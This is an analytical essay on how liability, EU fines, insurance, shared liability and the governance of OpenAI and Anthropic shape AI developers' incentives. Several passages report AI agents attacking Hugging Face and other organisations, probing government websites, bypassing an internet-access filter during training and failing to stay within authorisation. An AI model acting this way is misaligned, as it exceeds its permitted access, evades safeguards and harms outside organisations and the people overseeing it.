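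Differences in how much a failure immediately costs the owner help reconcile the three studies. A reactor fault stops production, whereas DuPont's PFOA emissions did not interrupt its sales of Teflon. Some AI failures are like reactor faults because the developer loses money immediately, but those that hurt only outsiders are more like the PFOA emissions.

### How share prices reacted to ChatGPT

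Investors can penalise a company for a risk before anything goes wrong by paying less for its shares. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect with an event study of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. An event study measures how much a share price moves around a piece of news beyond what market-wide movements would explain.

The sample contains 1,830 companies listed in the United States. It excludes technology companies, so the study covers businesses that might use AI, not the ones that develop it. The study uses existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well each company manages social risks. Companies with better ratings later suffered slightly fewer cyber attacks and data breaches, which suggests that the ratings contain some information about risk.

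From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies fell about 2.9% relative to the market benchmark, while shares in the best-rated fifth rose about 1.0%. For a company worth $10 billion, that gap of roughly four percentage points would amount to $400 million. The gap was larger among companies that were heavily exposed to AI, and ratings for data privacy and security mattered most.

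Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts for badly rated companies any more than for others. But options that protect investors against a steep fall in the badly rated companies' shares became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors started to demand a higher return for the risk of a rare, large loss. If they are right, poor risk management makes it more expensive for a company to raise money even before any accident happens.

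The evidence for this is only suggestive. Over the three trading days around the release, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. It becomes clear only over longer periods, and the main two-week window also included new American inflation figures and a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates. The basic comparison is not statistically significant with ratings from Sustainalytics, one of three agencies the study uses. However, badly rated companies again did worse than others when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, an event that drew attention to AI safety without revealing a better product.

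Even a much stronger result would not show what fraction of the loss returns to the company. A fall in the share price shows that some of it does, but the price reflects only the losses that investors expect the company itself to bear. If an AI failure would cost a company $100 million and strangers $1 billion, perfectly informed investors would subtract $100 million from the company's value and ignore the rest.

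Business customers can also use contracts to pass some of their losses back to a developer. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that AI providers have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. Such a promise gives the provider a reason to prevent the losses it covers, but not harm to bystanders.

### Fines that depend on revenue

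The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI practices that the Act bans, the maximum fine is 7% or €35 million.

OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to Trout, so a fine capped at 3% of revenue would have been at most $111 million. Sherwood News later reported, in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. The maximum fine on a year's revenue at that rate would be $600 million. If breaking the rules let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $1 billion, the release would be profitable even if that fine were certain. If the chance of the fine were one in two, the expected fine would be only $300 million.

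The ceiling also stays the same whether the model does $1 billion of harm or $1 trillion. A $600 million fine would be 60% of the smaller loss and 0.06% of the larger one. The ceiling is much higher for a company such as Alphabet, which owns Google, because it depends on the whole company's revenue. On $300 billion of revenue it would be $9 billion, which may be more than a single model earns.

Fines have one advantage over lawsuits, which is that the Commission doesn't have to wait for victims to appear before punishing a developer for failing to assess or reduce a risk. This avoids the delay that made pollution profitable for DuPont. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing access to European customers might worry a developer more than a fine.

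### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Because a developer's own system harmed an outside company, the case could eventually show how much of such a loss the developer bears. No reliable public figure exists yet for what the attack cost OpenAI. The company had to investigate and delayed some of its work on new models, but neither is a measure of how much of Hugging Face's loss it will pay.

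Investors do not appear to have lost confidence in OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But OpenAI's business was growing fast, and its valuation might have risen further without the break-in. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody can isolate the effect from price changes on the days around the news, as Ceccarelli and Wang did for other companies.

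### What compulsory insurance would change

Governments could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. Insurers charge more when an accident is more likely, so a developer would pay for part of the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial landlords who installed new roofs to reduce their premiums.

Insurers already cover many small AI losses, such as a business customer's claim over faulty code. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude acts resembling war, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also started to add exclusions for AI. These exclusions leave the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

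An invented example shows how much a requirement could achieve. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, which is worth $5 billion a year to society. Assume also that victims can prove their case, and that the insurer can see the safeguard and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The table shows the safeguard's yearly value to a small developer and a large one.

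| | Developer with $5 billion in assets | Developer with $200 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Compulsory cover of $20 billion | $125 million | $1.1 billion |

Insurance makes the safeguard five times as valuable to the small developer, but only 10% more valuable to the large one. Even with insurance, neither would pay $2 billion a year for it, although society should want it at that price.

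The table uses $20 billion because Trout takes this as the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. He finds that, among AI developers, the largest technology companies could clearly pay that much themselves but many start-ups might not be able to. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025, however, and some of those companies have grown enormously since. He concludes that a lack of assets is not the main problem insurance could solve in this industry.

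That conclusion depends on the size of the loss. The $20 billion limit is based on what insurers can afford, not on how much damage AI could do. A company that can easily pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against a $1 trillion disaster.

Trout puts more weight on competition, the lack of reward for safety research that rivals can copy, and founders' overconfidence. Insurance could help with overconfidence because the insurer's estimate of the risk replaces the developer's. Suppose the large developer in the table thinks the disaster is a tenth as likely as it really is. Without insurance, it values the safeguard at $100 million a year. With insurance, it saves another $100 million in premiums, so the safeguard is worth twice as much. Insurance therefore partly corrects the disagreement about risk that made liability fail in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, but only for the share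 of the loss that the insurer covers.

Some evidence suggests that insurers make their customers safer. Trout cites a study of American drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and became a further 30% safer. He also cites research in which insurance appears to have reduced severe pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks. Insurance sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse, presumably because companies became less careful once someone else was paying.

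### Why insurers may not demand the best level of safety

An insurer wants to reduce claims. It can do this by making accidents rarer or by making lawsuits harder to win, so reducing claims does not always reduce harm. If a company can escape liability by keeping no record of a danger, its insurer may benefit from this too.

Negligence law can also discourage insurers from funding safety research. Trout writes that insurers "will help raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar". Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Suppose one insurer covers every AI developer, and one developer invents a better safety test. If courts come to expect that test from everyone, the insurer will face more claims against the developers that don't use it. It therefore has a reason to bring careless developers up to the usual standard, but little reason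 to pay for research that would raise it.

Trout makes this point only about a monopoly insurer in a country where developers pay only if they were negligent. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for accidents even when the developer had followed the usual practice, so it would gain from any safeguard that saved more than it cost. But the scheme Trout recommends would almost certainly create a monopoly, so limiting the point to monopolies does little to reduce the concern.

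Trout's scheme would apply only to a few leading developers and only to catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons. Developers could not use insurance companies they owned, because those companies would have no independent view of the risk. After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to charge around 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and most to refuse to offer much more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If developers did not form one, governments could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly.

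A developer buying $2 billion of cover at a premium rate of 10% would pay $200 million a year. If the true chance of a full payout were 1%, only $20 million of that would reflect the expected loss, and most of the rest would be a charge for the insurer's uncertainty. A premium like this might persuade a developer to do less of a dangerous activity, but it would encourage better safeguards only if the insurer could recognise them and lower the premium. Trout accepts that insurers might at first have to rely on rough measures such as company size. They could still require particular precautions before agreeing to insure a developer.

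Insurers also have trouble with dangers that nobody has thought of. Trout finds that they have priced nuclear and cyber risks fairly well but did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long business closures during the Covid pandemic. Harms that emerge after decades, as with asbestos, are also difficult because by then the insurer can no longer change the behaviour of the company responsible.

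Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but he says it did not fund his research.

### Making rivals share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes another way to put more money at stake. If a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, all the other leading developers would cover the remaining damages, each paying a share based on how risky it was. American states already use a similar arrangement to protect the customers of failed insurance companies.

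Suppose the industry consists of the small developer from the insurance example and five large ones with $200 billion each. If the small developer causes the $1 trillion disaster, it pays $5 billion and each of the others pays $199 billion. The safeguard that halves the chance of this disaster is still worth only $25 million a year to the small developer. But it is worth $995 million a year to each of the other five, so the six companies together value it at $5 billion a year, as much as society does.

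Friedman expects this shared exposure to make developers watch one another, pay for audits and share safety technology. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Such cooperation might break competition law, so he suggests an explicit exemption.

The developers would still have to agree on who pays. If the safeguard costs $2 billion a year, none of the five large developers would buy it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. They would also need to inspect a rival's secret work to find out which safeguards it lacked. An exemption from competition law could make this easier, but established developers could also use it to keep out new ones.

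Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are better measures of the scale of a developer's work than of the care it takes. A developer that added an expensive safeguard without shrinking its business would owe the same share of its rivals' damages as before.

A developer's incentive to be careful also depends on when its rivals start to pay. In Friedman's simplest version, the developer responsible must exhaust its own money first, which leaves that incentive intact. He also considers having rivals pay earlier when the developer's collapse would be dangerous, for instance because a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. If rivals took over after the first $50 billion of damages, a developer with $200 billion would have only $50 billion at stake. Making it repay the money later would restore some of the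 lost incentive, if it survived and could afford to.

Shared liability could even strengthen one motive to race. In Tan's model of two rivals, a loss that falls equally on both does not discourage either from deploying first, as long as each expects the other to go ahead. If the developer that waits has to pay for the other's disaster, waiting becomes more expensive. A developer would then have more reason to prevent its rival's release, but less reason to wait if it could not.

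The proposal still works only if courts find someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The whole industry may also be judgment-proof for the largest harms. He mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The six developers in the example have about $1 trillion between them, which would cover 6% of such a loss. They might have even less after the disaster, because much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could destroy across the industry. Pooling can make six companies pay for a disaster that would ruin one of them, but the public still bears any loss beyond their combined assets. The two-stage approval rule does not have this limit.

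## Whether mission-based governance has changed what AI companies do

Courts, insurers and fines would make a developer pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have another reason to be careful. Both have committed in writing to benefiting humanity, and at each company a body other than ordinary investors chooses most or all of the directors. If this arrangement works, they should sometimes turn down money that Google or Meta would take.

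Few decisions can show whether a company's mission has changed what it does. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and do $10 billion of harm to outsiders. If the company expects to lose $3 billion from lawsuits and departing customers, it will cancel the release whatever its mission. If it expects to lose only $1 billion, a profit-maximiser will go ahead, but a company devoted to humanity will still cancel. An observer who sees a cancelled release usually can't tell which loss the managers expected.

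### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its application for tax exemption, it gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole (Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a commercial arm that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and dropped the caps. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

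OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Its most important term for deployment risk lets the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation demand changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a staff group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

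Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

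At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September, the foundation's shares would be worth about $364 billion. A delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the foundation about $3.6 billion that it could have spent on charity. The foundation is therefore unlikely to block releases carelessly, as guardians who own no shares might. But its stake also gives it a reason to approve a profitable release that it ought to stop.

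### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, but the company considered that form inadequate. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of such a corporation to balance the public's interests against profit, but doesn't give them a reason to do so or make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a trust with five trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits.

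The trust gained its power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees chose one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They also received advance notice of certain major decisions. Since February 2026, they have had the right to choose four of seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

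The right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors did not give the trustees a working majority. As loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of those four seats was empty in early October 2026, a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public. The trust and the shareholders had each elected three of the remaining six directors, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

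Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus filed in October, divides the company's common stock into five classes, and the final prospectus in November keeps the same division of power.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
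| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can choose all three directors, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Public investors can't outvote the founders, even with the support of every other shareholder. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters.

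The trust elects three of its four directors freely. It nominates the fourth, the board's seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news agency story. Experts expect the founders to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on it.

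Suppose the board disagrees about an expensive delay. The three directors the trust chose on its own want to wait, the three the founders chose want to release, and the seventh decides. The trust nominates the seventh director, so the founders can't install someone bolder, but the trustees can't replace that director with someone more cautious unless the committee agrees. The trust therefore has a majority only when the seventh director sides with it.

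If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the founders' special share without payment after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would then keep its board seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this arrangement as an old defence against hostile takeovers.

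### Who can overrule the trust

Critics worried early on that shareholders could change the trust, a power Fried and Reiter call the "kill switch". AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. When loops read the charter in force before the flotation, he found only one relevant provision, which allowed the trust's share to be converted into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. He concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

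The flotation seems to have moved this power towards insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the preliminary prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. If both are right, a public investor who wants bigger profits would be unlikely to remove the trustees without the founders' help, but the trustees are less secure against the founders.

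Who would stop a dangerous release is less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But the prospectus describes a power to elect and remove directors, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee are directors whom the trust elected. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule reserving model-release decisions for the board.

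Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support his view. The chair works in global health, and Anthropic added the economist Ben Bernanke in July 2026 and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees without a background in AI can still ask hard questions, but they will depend on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

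The trustees and founders share control of Anthropic, but only the founders gain financially if it prospers. Together they held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion. A decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost the seven founders about $14 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so about $11 billion of that would come out of future donations. The promise reduces what they personally lose by being careful, though a founder who hopes to do great good with the money may mind losing it just as much.

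### Google and Meta as a comparison

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary for-profit corporations. No trust or foundation chooses their directors, who have no legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose. Their public statements differ much less from those of OpenAI and Anthropic than their governance does. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", which is hard to distinguish from the other two companies' missions.

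Founders also dominate these companies. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, because their shares carry extra votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with this kind of arrangement. Extra votes protect a founder who wants to give up profit for safety as much as one who wants to spend it on racing competitors. If Zuckerberg delayed a model for a year, for example, other shareholders could not remove him.

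Meta has one of Anthropic's two layers of control. The only real difference is Anthropic's trust, which has existed in its present form for less than a year.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

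An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because trust between them had broken down, and that concerns about AI safety had not prompted the decision. Many people saw the dismissal as a fight about safety, and accounts of what happened still differ. The board was not refusing a profitable release, so the episode provides little evidence of how it would have handled one.

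The OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive in 2023 tested whether a mission-based board can use its powers. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but the dismissal did not last. Rivalry helps to explain why, because the staff could credibly threaten to leave for Microsoft. Liability and regulation seem to have played little part. OpenAI's current structure gives the foundation a right to remove directors, but the nonprofit already had enough legal power in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive. The memorandum with California adds a new check, since a state official can now object if the company ignores the safety committee.

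If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, the company has given a formal vote to the same groups that defeated OpenAI's board without one in 2023. They might not need to revolt, which could prevent a similarly chaotic week, but the trustees would also be easier to overrule.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the danger. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that promise and relies on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

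Rivalry best explains the decision, because the new condition refers to rivals. But the company's mission could also lead it to keep going, since a developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has a public-spirited reason to stay ahead. A company that cared only about profit would keep going too, and could give the same public-spirited reason.

The change also shows how weak the old promise was, because Anthropic could withdraw it without permission from a court or regulator. It did so in the same month that the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees may have objected and lost, or the argument about rivals may have convinced them, but outsiders cannot tell which.

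The company has since taken a similar position on slowing the whole industry. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, where the rest of the plan depends on other companies joining in. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but one that slows down alone could lose its place in the market. Anthropic has therefore committed itself unconditionally only to the part of its proposal that would hurt its business less.

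That may be sensible if one company's restraint achieves little, as it does in several race models, but it is weak evidence that the mission overrides profit. Mowshowitz also complains that the prospectus plays down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety in order to make the company sound like a normal business.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

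Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, so it is uncertain which events most influenced the company. OpenAI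 said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Both a mission to benefit humanity and self-interest would justify every one of these pauses. Companies that suffer a break-in notice quickly and can afford lawyers, so a developer is likely to pay for much of this kind of harm. A developer that can't control an agent in training also endangers its own systems. Regulators were also watching. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation of several AI companies, which one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September.

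The August pause probably cost OpenAI little, too. Its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by then, according to The Business Times. If the next model would have raised revenue by a quarter and the pause delayed it by two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about $385 million, or 0.03% of the valuation it was seeking a month later. A second attack like the one on Hugging Face could easily have cost more. The September pause was broader and had no fixed end, so it may have cost far more, but OpenAI announced it when its own expected losses from another incident were also unusually high.

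Rivalry normally discourages a pause. It had less force in August because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work within a few weeks of each other, so each lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone. There is no sign that they agreed to do this, and their recent break-ins are enough to explain the timing.

### A model that OpenAI shelved and one that Meta delayed

At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

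This is better evidence of restraint than the August pause. OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to sell within weeks, and acted on tests of a model it had not yet released to the public. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A bank would not want it handling customer accounts, and would know which company to sue if something went wrong. After the summer's incidents, another failure would have hurt OpenAI's reputation more than usual.

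Who made the decision matters as much as why. The new structure would have changed what the company did if the foundation's safety committee had stopped a release that Altman wanted. If Altman stopped it himself, the decision is explained by his judgement or the commercial risks he faced. The reported test results are consistent with either the committee or Altman having made the decision.

For comparison, Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He mentioned the delay while implying that AI companies did not need to slow down together. The prospect of regulation may therefore explain at least why he announced the delay, because a company that appears to restrain itself has a stronger case against new rules.

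If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, an ordinary company found enough reason to delay a model without a trust, a foundation or a public benefit purpose, so a mission isn't needed to explain similar delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the model was simply late, a company can easily present a delay as caution, which would make the other companies' statements less convincing too.

The strongest evidence that Anthropic's structure has changed what it does is its decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The company made that decision before the summer's disclosures of break-ins by AI agents, and Amodei says it lost part of its lead over rivals as a result. Liability, reputation or the commercial advantages of restricted access could still explain the decision. But competition explains it less well than it explains the company's other decisions, because a profit-maximising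 developer with only a few months' lead would have been tempted to sell access to the public.

### The AI Now study

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, published Lévesque's study on the day Anthropic went public. Lévesque uses charters, company filings and press reports to compare Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and see whether their legal structures affect what they do. Because OpenAI has changed its structure twice, she can also compare the company before and after each change. She ends by considering how outsiders could enforce the companies' missions.

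Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. Although their legal structures differ, training and running advanced models costs so much that each company must keep investors and customers satisfied. She doubts that any of them has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so is costly.

The evidence supports part of this. OpenAI removed its caps on returns and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and both changes made it easier to compete. Each change in OpenAI's structure also gave investors a larger claim on its profits.

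The evidence doesn't establish that the companies resolve every conflict in favour of profit. The decision to withhold Mythos is hard to reconcile with that claim unless withholding the model was profitable. Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of a legal structure. Anthropic differs from Google in its age, founders, products and dependence on outside money, any of which could make it more or less careful. If Anthropic's structure made it slightly more cautious and its need for capital made it slightly less so, it might behave much like Google even though the structure had an effect.

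The companies may also behave similarly because those with mission-based governance influenced the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic may have led customers and officials to expect every developer to publish safety policies and delay risky releases, which pushed Google and Meta to do the same. Comparing the companies can't detect an influence that has spread to all of them.

### More investors and larger bills

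The flotation brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought shares in a private sale alongside it. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them other rights, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has pressured the company.

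Anthropic needs the money because it orders computing capacity long before it uses it. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. If a long pause drove customers away, the company could be unable to pay from its income alone. The cash from the flotation would cover about 20 months of commitments at the coming year's rate, so for now the company has enough money to be careful. It will need continued growth to pay its later bills.

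Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, NDTV Profit reports. It also warns that competition, the loss of senior staff or very fast growth could pull it away from its mission, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning is good evidence of what the directors will do. The first warning still helps the directors, because an investor who bought shares after reading it will find it harder to complain about a delay.

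Anthropic decides for itself what counts as benefiting humanity. According to experts cited in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026), this gives it wide leeway. It could defend withholding a model as protecting the public, and releasing the same model as spreading the benefits of AI or staying ahead of careless rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that its business will lose to rivals if that plan fails. A director who accepts this will rarely see a conflict between the mission and moving fast.

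Aprill says it is hard to know how well OpenAI's directors do their job because the law requires the company to publish so little. Anthropic, as a listed company, must publish regular accounts and report when a director leaves, so outsiders will see more than before. If the trustees removed a director over a release, investors and the public would learn of the departure within days. They would probably learn nothing if the seven directors settled a disagreement over a release among themselves.
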